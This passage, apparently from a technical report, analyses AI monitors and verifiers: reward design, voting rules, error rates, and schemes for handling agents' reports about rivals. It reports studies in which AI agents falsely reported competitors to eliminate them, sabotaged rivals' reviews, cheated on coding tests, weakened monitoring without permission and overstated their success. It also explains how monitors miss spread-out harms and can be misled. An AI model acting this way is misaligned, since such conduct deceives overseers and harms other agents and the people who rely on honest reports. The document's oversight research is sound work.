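Kong and colleagues found that rewarding a verifier's reasons can also improve its verdicts. Their verifier caught 67.3% of flawed proofs when trained on verdicts alone and 72.1% when also rewarded for its reasons, and it accepted about 66% of valid proofs either way. The reward compared each analysis with one written by an expert, so it also penalised the verifier for overlooking the main error. This only partly closed the loophole, because a correct verdict with a poor reason still earned half the reward.

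### What a product reward does to the threshold

A product reward also changes when a monitor should flag. Suppose a hit earns *r* points if its evidence passes the check and nothing if it doesn't, and a correct pass earns one point. Errors earn nothing. If the evidence for a real harm passes with probability *q*, flagging a case that is harmful with probability *p* earns *p* × *q* × *r* on average, and letting it through earns 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when the odds of harm exceed 1 to *q* × *r*, so:

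effective cost ratio = *q* × *r*

If the intended ratio is 20 and the evidence passes half the time, the effective ratio is 10, and the flags in the running example stay informative. If the evidence passes only a quarter of the time, the effective ratio falls to 5, which is below the limit of 5.4, so the monitor does best by flagging nothing. The developer can compensate by dividing the intended ratio by *q*, the probability that the evidence passes, but this works only if evidence is about equally easy to provide for every kind of harm.

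### Why a stated issue is easier to check

A monitor looking for harm in a 500-step session has to consider every step and many combinations of steps. If it reports that the agent sent the customer table to an outside address at step 212, a checker can go straight to that step and look for anything that authorised the transfer.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is enough for someone to evaluate the claim. The critique is valid if a checker with a fixed budget upholds it. A monitor that clears a session has no comparable witness, because confirming that the session contains no harm means reading all of it.

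*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on people. People working alone answered 66% of school maths questions correctly. Accuracy was 83% for those who judged two earlier answers, and 91% for those who also had two critiques of those answers. Some of this gain came from the extra work in the later stages, since a majority vote of independent answers with the same total effort as the last stage reached 82%.

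Most of the AI models tested showed no such gain. When one 14-billion-parameter model judged two wrong answers, it found the right answer only about 1% of the time. DeepSeek's checker was trained specifically for its task, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model without that training would perform as well.

### How votes replaced human labels

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for experts to find and labelling new proofs took longer, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each proof. The checker independently reviews each analysis that reports an issue several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score it received, that score becomes its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof is labelled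 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

Voting helps because each check only has to be right more often than not. If each check is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But the checks only vote on issues that an analysis has raised, so if every analysis overlooks the same flaw, the proof gets a perfect label of 1, and training then penalises the next verifier for finding that flaw. Having experts occasionally review proofs labelled 1 would guard against this, much as auditing unflagged cases does for a monitor.

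### Accepting a case only if every check agrees

Majority votes work less well for finding errors than for confirming them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting barely improved the detection of flawed proofs, because any one reading is unlikely to spot a subtle error. If each of eight independent readings catches a harmful case 30% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 1% of the time, a majority vote would catch only 6% of harmful cases. Flagging a case whenever at least one reading flags it would catch 94% but raise the false alarm rate to 7.7%.

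For *n* independent checks with hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, this rule gives:

combined hit rate = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Both rates can only rise. For the monitor in the running example, which already has a high hit rate, the rule mostly adds false alarms:

| Checks that must all accept | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
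| 1 | 90% | 10% | 11,600 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 20,600 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 34% | 35,700 | 5.6% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 57% | 57,800 | 3.5% |

With 50 checks, the false alarm rate would reach 99.5%. The system would flag nearly everything, even though each check would be as informative as before.

Kong and colleagues use this rule with eight readings, accepting a proof only if all eight accept it. On 94 held-out proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the readings' errors had been independent, the rule would have caught practically every flawed proof and accepted only 19% of valid ones. All eight readings came from the same model, so their verdicts were mostly the same.

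In this test, rejections were no more informative than before, with a likelihood ratio still at about 4.1. Acceptances became more reliable, with their likelihood ratio falling from 0.28 to 0.19. The rule therefore suits an operator who mainly needs to trust accepted cases. But the test was small, and the loss of two percentage points among valid proofs may reflect only one or two proofs.

Stated reasons also help people decide whether an apparent false alarm was a mistake. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5, under a similar rule, had rejected a proof that human graders had marked correct. In nine it had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in nine it had objected to something minor, and in two its objection was nonsense. For a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, but without the stated reasons, all 40 rejections would have counted as mistakes.

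### CriticGPT and the number of claims

OpenAI had faced the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code by quoting passages and commenting on what was wrong with them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. The contractors then compared several reviews of the altered code, rating, among other things, whether each review caught the inserted bug and whether it invented others. OpenAI used these ratings to train a reward model, which scored CriticGPT's reviews during training.

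The more claims a review made, the more likely it was to catch the inserted bug, but also to include an invented or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate reviews for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A higher modifier favours longer reviews. The researchers tried four values, which produced averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and made the value that averaged four the standard setting. They could measure the trade-off this way but didn't know which balance would best help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training.

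Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented problems. But according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing invented bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor for everyday use that puts precision ahead of the hit rate.

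### When false evidence is convincing

A checker can also accept a bad reason because it sounds plausible. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without explanations, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a plain explanation. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect as plain ones.

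The models also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations had mainly made them more likely to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so most of the change was not visible in that figure. The developer should track the checker's two error rates separately, as with the monitor itself.

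Training makes a checker's errors more serious. If the checker reliably accepts one kind of invented issue, training rewards the monitor for reporting that kind, and such reports become more common. A simple program can catch made-up quotations by searching the record for the exact words, but it can't catch a false interpretation of a genuine quotation.

A checker may also avoid being misled by an error but still fail to report it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), AI models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings but corrected it in only 9%, or 25% when their instructions made correction a duty. A checker's instructions should therefore require a separate verdict on each stated issue.

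### Harms that leave nothing to quote

Some harms have no single incriminating passage. An agent might leak data through a series of requests that each look ordinary, or skip a safety test it was supposed to run. OpenAI acknowledged that its CriticGPT work dealt with errors that a reviewer can point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer. In Kong and colleagues' test, faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted. The researchers suggest that current models struggle to examine an argument as a whole.

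Missing evidence can also look like evidence that nothing is wrong. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges had to identify outdated documents when given both the old and new versions. They caught fewer when an incomplete record accompanied the documents, even if the record's only statement was that it listed no replacement, which was true.

Some absences are easy to check. If an agent claims at step 40 that all tests passed, the monitor can quote the claim and the checker can search the earlier steps for a test command. But when a leak is spread over many requests, the monitor's evidence may pass the check only a fifth of the time, even when the monitor is right. A product reward with an intended ratio of 20 then has an effective ratio of 4 for such leaks, so in the running example the monitor would learn to let them all through.

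One way to avoid this is to reward the probability of harm and the evidence separately. The monitor would report a probability for every case, scored with a proper scoring rule, and could leave the evidence blank. Confirmed evidence would earn a bonus, refuted evidence would incur an equal penalty, and a blank would earn nothing, so offering evidence would increase the expected reward only if it was more likely than not to be confirmed. The monitor could then report a 40% chance of harm without inventing a reason, and an auditor would know to read the whole session.

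## AI agents that report their competitors

A monitor usually gains nothing from what happens to the model it flags, but an agent that reports a competitor can benefit if that competitor is removed. Removing a rival leaves more customers or votes for the remaining agents, so a false report can benefit the reporter even if the platform offers no reward for reporting.

### Three simulated competitions

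Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what language models do in this position. They built three environments, each with written rules adapted from real ones:

| Environment | What agents do | What they compete for |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 16 to 64 agents advertise products | The votes of 64 simulated users each round |
| Chatbots | 16 to 64 agents meet in pairs and answer the same request | The votes of five simulated users per pair |
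| Fishing | 4 to 20 agents harvest one lake | Fish, from a stock that regrows but can collapse |

Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent can report others for breaking the rules, giving a reason each time. If the platform removes an agent, that agent earns nothing from then on.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting, and trained matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They made the others with prompts. In the mildest prompt, they told the agent to win at all costs. In the next, they hinted that it could eliminate competitors, and in the bluntest, they told it to use reports to do so.

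The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, although nobody had trained them to. Some wrote down their motives, including one that decided to report an agent with a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". When the platform removed every reported agent, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in these two environments.

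In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so accurate reports benefited the reporter. Advertisers have no such reason to care whether a rival they remove was honest. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports even when fishing, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

The main results held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. The rate of false reports didn't clearly depend on how many agents were competing.

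Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, found similar behaviour in a simulated academic conference where language models submitted papers and reviewed their rivals'. A DeepSeek model marked down a rival's paper in 12% to 20% of the cases where it could, and in 75% to 80% when it belonged to a ring of five agents that favoured one another's papers. Ring members have a rational motive for this, because a place that an outsider's paper loses may go to any of them. But members told to count only their own papers still marked down 39% of outsiders' papers, compared with 12% for agents outside a ring. The instructions listed marking down as an option, so the experiment shows that models are willing to do it, whereas Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents came up with the abuse themselves.

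### Five rules for handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for how the platform handles a report. Four use a checking model, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions.

| Rule | What the platform does | What a false reporter risks |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes anyone an agent reports | Nothing |
| Checked | Removes the accused if the checking model finds a clear violation | Nothing |
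| Backfire | Same as Checked, but removes the reporter if the check fails | Its place in the competition |
| RepVote | Checks only when reports from reliable enough agents add up | Some influence over later checks |
| EscRepVote | Same as RepVote, with heavier and growing penalties for rejected reports | Most of its influence |

If 32 agents in a social media simulation write equally popular posts, each gets two of the 64 votes per round. Removing one agent raises that to 64/31, or about 2.06, so each remaining agent gets about 3% more. Suppose also that the checking model wrongly accepts 10% of false reports.

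Under Naive, a false report always produces the 3% gain. Under Checked, it usually fails, but the reporter can try again next round without penalty. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The platform also has to pay for every check.

Under Backfire, a false report has a 10% chance of gaining the reporter 3% and a 90% chance of losing it everything. An agent that understood these odds and cared only about votes would never file one. It would rarely file honest reports either, because a report is worth the risk only if it is at least 97% likely to pass the check. Backfire also punishes an honest mistake as severely as a deliberate lie, so an agent that reports out of duty has a 41% chance of losing everything within five reports if the checking model accepts nine in ten of its reports.

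The agents in the experiment probably didn't weigh these odds. The reporting prompt, which was the same under every rule, included a warning that a report could get its target banned but didn't mention a penalty for the reporter. Each round, the agents saw a list of banned agents without the reasons for the bans. The results therefore mostly show how well each rule sorts good reports from bad ones, and little about how well a known penalty would deter false reports.

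### Reputations that fall faster than they rise

RepVote and EscRepVote keep a reputation for every agent. If the checking model has confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, then:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty)

In RepVote the penalty is *f*, so a rejected report counts as much as a confirmed one. An asymmetric version multiplies the penalty by a factor *k*, which Ye and Steinhardt set to 3. EscRepVote also increases the penalty for each successive rejected report, adding 3 for the first, 6 for the second and 9 for the third.

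A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports a rival, the platform adds the agent's reputation to the rival's suspicion score, and it runs a check once that score reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record has to report the same rival repeatedly or have other agents report it too.

Suppose an agent has five confirmed reports and five rejected ones. Its reputation is 7/13, or 0.54, with symmetric penalties, 7/23, or 0.30, with asymmetric penalties, and 7/53, or 0.13, with escalating penalties. Triggering a check would take two reports from agents like this with symmetric penalties, three with asymmetric penalties and six with escalating ones.

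The escalation is meant to stop reputation laundering, in which an agent files true reports to earn the freedom to file false ones. The formula gives the price of doing so:

| Penalty | Reputation after five confirmed and five rejected | Confirmed reports needed to offset five rejected | Most rejections among 300 reports without ending below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.54 | 10 | 100 |
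| Asymmetric | 0.30 | 30 | 42 |
| Escalating | 0.13 | 90 | 9 |

Ye and Steinhardt prove that, under escalating penalties, any agent with a fixed share of rejected reports eventually loses all its reputation. They present this as a defence against laundering, but it applies equally to honest agents that make mistakes. If the checking model rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation is back to 2/3 after 20 reports and down to 0.36 after 100. A simulation of 15 rounds is probably too short for this to do much harm, but a monitor that files reports for months would eventually be ignored.

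One solution is to give older mistakes less weight. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposed system for auditing AI services, each new vote by an auditor makes up 10% of that auditor's reputation, and the weight of earlier votes shrinks. This also lets a dishonest auditor regain reputation sooner. Another weakness is that *TRUST* counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus, so an auditor who is the only one to notice a violation loses reputation for reporting it.

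### How the rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 settings, combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. Their score measures how much faster a rule removes agents that broke the rules than agents that didn't. Removing agents at random scores 1.

| Rule | Social media, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
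|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire catches bad agents through their own false reports, so it works less well when they file fewer, and it still removes good agents for honest mistakes or for mistakes by the checking model. Its highest and lowest scores both come from the chatbot environment. It scored 6.83 when bad agents were explicitly prompted to abuse reports, because they filed so many false ones that they got themselves removed. Against the fine-tuned agents it scored 0.72, which is worse than chance.

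EscRepVote never removes an agent for making a report that is rejected. It gives that agent's later reports less weight, and relies on other agents' reports to remove bad agents. Removing them this way can take longer, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In eight of them, it also used less computation for checks than Checked did. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. A platform that expected blatant abuse might prefer Backfire, which came first in five settings, compared with four for EscRepVote.

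Small differences between scores may be noise. Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting eight times for the main comparison. When they ran EscRepVote four more times with the same penalties, its score against fine-tuned agents on social media was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The evidence against Naive is much stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking of the other rules.

The scores also depend on which agents a language model, GPT-5-mini, labeled as having broken the rules. A stronger model that read the full transcripts gave the same label to 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5-mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger model found. A report against one of these missed violators would count as false, so the true number of false reports is probably somewhat lower. Ye and Steinhardt checked one model against another, and human judges might have disagreed with both.

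Real agents are also harder to classify as good or bad than simulated ones. A single clear violation in 15 rounds put an agent in the same category as one that cheated constantly. The researchers designed every agent to be either good or bad, so none was honest for months and then used its reputation against one important rival. No agent tried to manipulate the checking model either, though a capable agent might find that easier than winning over other reporters.

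### Bounties for reporters

All five rules rely on agents volunteering reports. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose paying agents for these reports. An agent that noticed others colluding, for example by taking turns to win auctions, would report them and collect a bounty if a person or an automated overseer confirmed the collusion.

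Paying AI agents to report their competitors, like a bug bounty, attracts false reports if there is no penalty for a failed one. The reporter already benefits from losing a rival, and the bounty adds to that benefit. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that checking false reports could overwhelm the system. If the bounty is too high, agents might even take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect it.

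They also suggest using dedicated reporters that watch the competition without taking part in it. These reporters would gain nothing from eliminating a rival, but they could still be tempted to invent cases for the bounty. Ye and Steinhardt also mention requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds. The reviewer then can't pick its most dangerous competitor, but it can still lie about the agent it is assigned.

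### Deposits that a reporter can lose

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme that uses deposits like TrueBit's for robots and other agents that share physical tasks. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion puts down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the report fails. If the report succeeds, the reporter gets its second deposit back, along with the joining deposits of the agents it exposed. The scheme also hides the reporter's identity to prevent retaliation.

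A deposit differs from a fee on every report, like the one Takáts proposed for banks, because an accurate reporter normally gets its money back. But the reward grows with the number of agents accused, which gives a reporter a reason to exaggerate how many were involved. If an agent falsely accuses one other, it could win as much as it could lose, so lying is profitable on average only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. If it accuses four, it could win four times its deposit, so it needs only a chance of more than 20%.

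In Liu and colleagues' simulation of ten agents, false reporters ended with about 6,000 units and honest agents with 7,000. The difference is the 1,000-unit deposit, which false reporters lost because the system manager rejected every false report. The simulation therefore doesn't show what would happen if the manager made mistakes. They also tested the scheme without the joining deposit, but gave only a theoretical argument that the reporting deposit was necessary.

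*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models employees who report corporate fraud to courts that sometimes reach the wrong verdict. An employee earns a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty if it doesn't. Reporting is worthwhile when the odds of a conviction exceed the penalty divided by the reward. If the court is right 90% of the time, those odds are 9 to 1 for a guilty firm and 1 to 9 for an innocent one. Any penalty between one ninth of the reward and nine times the reward then leads employees to report only guilty firms. A penalty equal to the reward works as long as the court is right more than half the time about both guilty and innocent firms.

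### When a deposit silences honest reporters

Employees in that model know whether their firm is guilty, but an agent that watches a competitor often doesn't know whether the competitor is. A deposit that stops liars from reporting may therefore also stop an honest agent with a reasonable suspicion.

Suppose removing a rival is worth 10 units to the reporter and there is no bounty. A checking model accepts 90% of reports about agents that broke the rules and 10% of reports about agents that didn't. If the reporter thinks its rival broke the rules with probability *p*, the chance that the check succeeds is:

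*a* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

Reporting is worthwhile if *a* × 10 is greater than (1 − *a*) × deposit. The largest deposit the reporter would risk is therefore 10 × *a* / (1 − *a*):

| Reporter's belief that the rival broke the rules | Chance that the check succeeds | Largest deposit it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (a deliberate lie) | 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 26% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 90% | 90 |

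A deposit of 2 units deters lies but still lets an agent report a violation it thinks is 20% likely. A deposit of 5 units deters that report, and a deposit of more than 10 deters an agent from reporting even a violation it thinks is 50% likely.

Whether that silence is bad depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold for a flag is 20%, so a deposit of 3.5 is exactly right. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 4.8% and the ideal deposit to 1.6, barely above the level below which lying is profitable. A less accurate checking model leaves even less room between a deposit that stops lies and one that also stops honest reports. If the model is right only 70% of the time, lies stop at a deposit of 4.3, and the agent with a 20% suspicion stops reporting at 6.1.

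A deposit also discourages the wrong reporters first. Without a bounty, a monitor that doesn't compete with the watched agent gains nothing from the agent's removal, so it would never risk a deposit, while a competitor still might. A bounty of 10 units fixes this. The competitor now stands to gain 20 units, so the deposit must exceed 2.2 to deter its lies. The neutral monitor stands to gain 10 and will report a 20% suspicion if the deposit is below 3.5. A deposit of 3 meets both conditions. Bounties and deposits work better together than alone, provided that the agents, or the people who train and deploy them, respond to the money.

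### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad reputation could escape it by returning under a new name. None of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations tested this, because their agents couldn't leave and come back. An agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.13 could return with a reputation of 2/3, and its next report would be enough by itself to trigger a check. If nothing stops agents from taking new names, EscRepVote protects the platform little better than Checked. Giving newcomers a lower reputation would help, but the platform would then ignore honest newcomers too.

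*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that sell services and can, at each point, either keep working honestly or cheat once and start again with a worse reputation. The cheaper and quicker it is to rebuild a reputation, the less the threat of losing it deters cheating. A deposit helps because an agent that cheats loses the money even if it returns under a new name. But Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

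*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes registering every agent under a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. It would also require a deposit before an agent takes on high-stakes tasks, forfeited for malicious or negligent conduct. The deposit covers everything the agent does, so it would penalize a false report only if the overseer counted that report as misconduct.

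Even if agents have permanent identities, a platform must still decide what counts as the same agent. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who changes 1% of a model's parameters and releases it as a new model to escape the old one's record. A platform could avoid this decision by attaching the record to the owner and applying it to every agent the owner deploys. One careless agent would then reduce the influence of all the owner's other agents, including those whose reports had always been accurate.

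## Error rates of AI monitors in tests and in use

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones. Researchers and AI companies have measured many real monitors, and some do much worse than this on difficult test cases, while a few do much better on ordinary work. However, the companies that use monitors rarely publish both the rate of misses and the rate of false alarms.

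### 22 models on the same cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* has 3,010 test cases in 1,505 pairs. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless response to the same request. There are three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), where a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one.
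- Specification gaming (876 cases), where a model exploits a loophole in how someone will grade its work, for example by inventing references that nobody will check.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open models. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast raised the fewest false alarms. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). On the trend line, a monitor that misses 10% of harmful cases flags 45% of harmless ones, and a monitor that misses 50% flags 28%. If 2% of cases were harmful, the two monitors would have almost the same precision, 3.9% and 3.5%.

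They also published detailed results for four of the monitors under three prompts. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also required quoted evidence, and a third showed the monitor a few labelled examples first. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate:

| Monitor | Verdict only | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
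| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

At a 2% base rate, 4.6% of Gemini's flags would be correct under the first prompt, and 3.5% of Qwen's. In the running example, Gemini would raise about 37,000 flags a day, of which 1,700 would be correct. If the operator used its 500 audits on randomly chosen flags, it would find 23 harmful cases instead of 78. By the limits derived earlier, acting on Gemini's flags makes sense only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

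These false alarm rates are probably higher than the same monitors would have on routine work. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so any loophole or misleading hint in it appears in the monitor's input even when the watched model ignored it. Some of the labels are also debatable. For questions about harmful topics, the response labeled harmless is the one of two that human raters preferred, but it may still be harmful. Yang and colleagues also chose mainly inexpensive models, because monitors have to process so much text. Stronger models now exist and would probably do better.

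### When the monitor has to quote evidence

Asking for quotations lowered the miss rate of all four monitors. It raised the false alarm rate of three and lowered that of the fourth, Qwen3-14B. At a 2% base rate, Gemini's precision would fall from 4.6% to 3.2%, and Qwen3-14B's would rise from 3.5% to 4.3%.

The effect also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. These are Gemini's miss and false alarm rates:

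| Misbehaviour | Verdict only | Quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 6%, 40% | 1%, 66% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 24%, 18% | 17%, 36% |
| Specification gaming | 21%, 55% | 5%, 75% |

With quotations, Gemini caught 95% of specification gaming but also flagged three-quarters of the honest responses, a likelihood ratio of only 1.27. The monitor was therefore close to flagging everything on this kind of case, though it could still tell honest responses from misbehavior on other kinds, a difference that an average over all cases would hide.

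Labelled examples also moved the two error rates in opposite directions for most of the monitors. For DeepSeek-V3 they reduced false alarms and increased misses, and for GPT-4o mini they did the reverse. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly shift the balance between false alarms and misses and don't make the monitor more reliable.

### Training a small monitor

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on up to 153,581 labelled examples. The examples covered safety violations and sycophancy but not specification gaming, so the researchers could test whether a monitor trained on familiar misbehaviour recognises an unfamiliar kind. Each cell again gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate:

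| Training data | Insecure code | Specification gaming in code | Specification gaming in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59%, 29% | 49%, 35% | 33%, 11% |
| Secure and insecure code | 0%, 3% | 86%, 6% | 47%, 0% |
| Sycophantic and honest answers | 21%, 67% | 7%, 89% | 1%, 64% |
| Everything | 0%, 2% | 70%, 7% | 35%, 2% |

Training on code made the monitor almost perfect at recognising insecure code, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers made it flag nearly everything. Even when trained on all the examples, it missed 70% of specification gaming in code, compared with 49% before any training. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that what a monitor learns about familiar misbehaviour transfers poorly to unfamiliar kinds. They found the same pattern in a model with eight billion parameters.

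The results look somewhat different when false alarms are counted. Training on everything raised the miss rate on specification gaming in code from 49% to 70%, but it cut the false alarm rate from 35% to 7%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag rose from 1.5 to 4.3. In the larger model, misses rose from 43% to 78% while false alarms fell from 47% to 0.7%. At a 2% base rate, the larger model's precision would rise from 2.4% to roughly 39%, although the second figure depends on very few false alarms.

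Training made the monitors much less likely to flag unfamiliar cases, but it made their flags more informative. A lower threshold might have caught many of the missed cases, but Yang and colleagues can't tell because they collected verdicts rather than confidence scores. An operator who relied on these verdicts would still miss most of the specification gaming in code.

### Comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate

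With quotations, Gemini made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, so it is hard to say whether it was a better monitor with or without them. Researchers can avoid this problem if the monitor returns a score. They run each monitor on harmless cases, set its threshold so that it flags a fixed share of them, such as 2%, and then compare how many harmful cases each monitor catches at its threshold. A monitor that gives higher scores to every case gains no advantage, because its threshold is also set higher.

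Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used this method to study monitors that look for cheating on programming tasks. They gave models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The researchers therefore knew which cases were harmful without having to judge them. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) read the transcripts and scored each from 1 to 10 for signs of misbehaviour.

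On one set of tasks, Haiku caught 86% of the cheating by an ordinary model without seeing that model's reasoning. With a 2% false alarm rate and a 2% base rate, 47% of its flags would be correct. In the running example, auditing 500 of its flags at random would find about 234 harmful cases, ten times as many as with Gemini's flags. The two monitors faced different cases, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of a low false alarm rate than for a difference between the models.

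The 2% false alarm rate is imprecise. Khursheed and colleagues set the thresholds for these tasks using 187 harmless transcripts, so 2% is only about four transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flags four of 187 could plausibly have an actual false alarm rate anywhere from 0.6% to 5.4%. Across that range, Haiku's precision would fall from about 75% to 25%. A ten-point scale adds to the imprecision because many transcripts share a score. For example, if 1% of harmless transcripts score 7 or more and 5% score 6 or more, no whole-number threshold gives 2%.

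Even at a fixed false alarm rate, a monitor's hit rate depends on the kinds of harm in the test, much as its false alarm rate depends on the kinds of harmless behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues trained some of the models to follow a written set of rules before rewarding them for cheating. On a second set of tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the ordinary model's. But on the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught about the same share from each. Most of the difference came from which tasks the models had cheated on.

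The choice of 2% is only a convention, and the monitor that is best at 2% may not be best at 0.1%.

### How rare misbehaviour is in real sessions

The 2% base rate in the running example is close to some recent measurements. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts from a public dataset and from the researchers' own coding agents. In 1.9% of the public dataset's sessions, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission in ways the researchers considered severe. In 1.8%, they seriously overstated their success.

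Measurements like these also contain false alarms and misses. The researchers built judges to label the transcripts, and a judge that caught 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would give a rate of 1.9% when the true rate was 1%. The rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or actions. A session may contain hundreds of actions, so if 2% of sessions include a harmful action, the share of actions that are harmful can be far lower.

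### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every code change its engineers propose. The reviewer reads the change, can look at the rest of the code and run it, and leaves comments on possible bugs. Trębacz and colleagues published the payoff they want each comment to maximise:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

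Write *S* for the cost saved, *V* for the cost of verification and *F* for the cost of a false alarm. A comment is worth showing when its value is above zero, which rearranges to:

show when *p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

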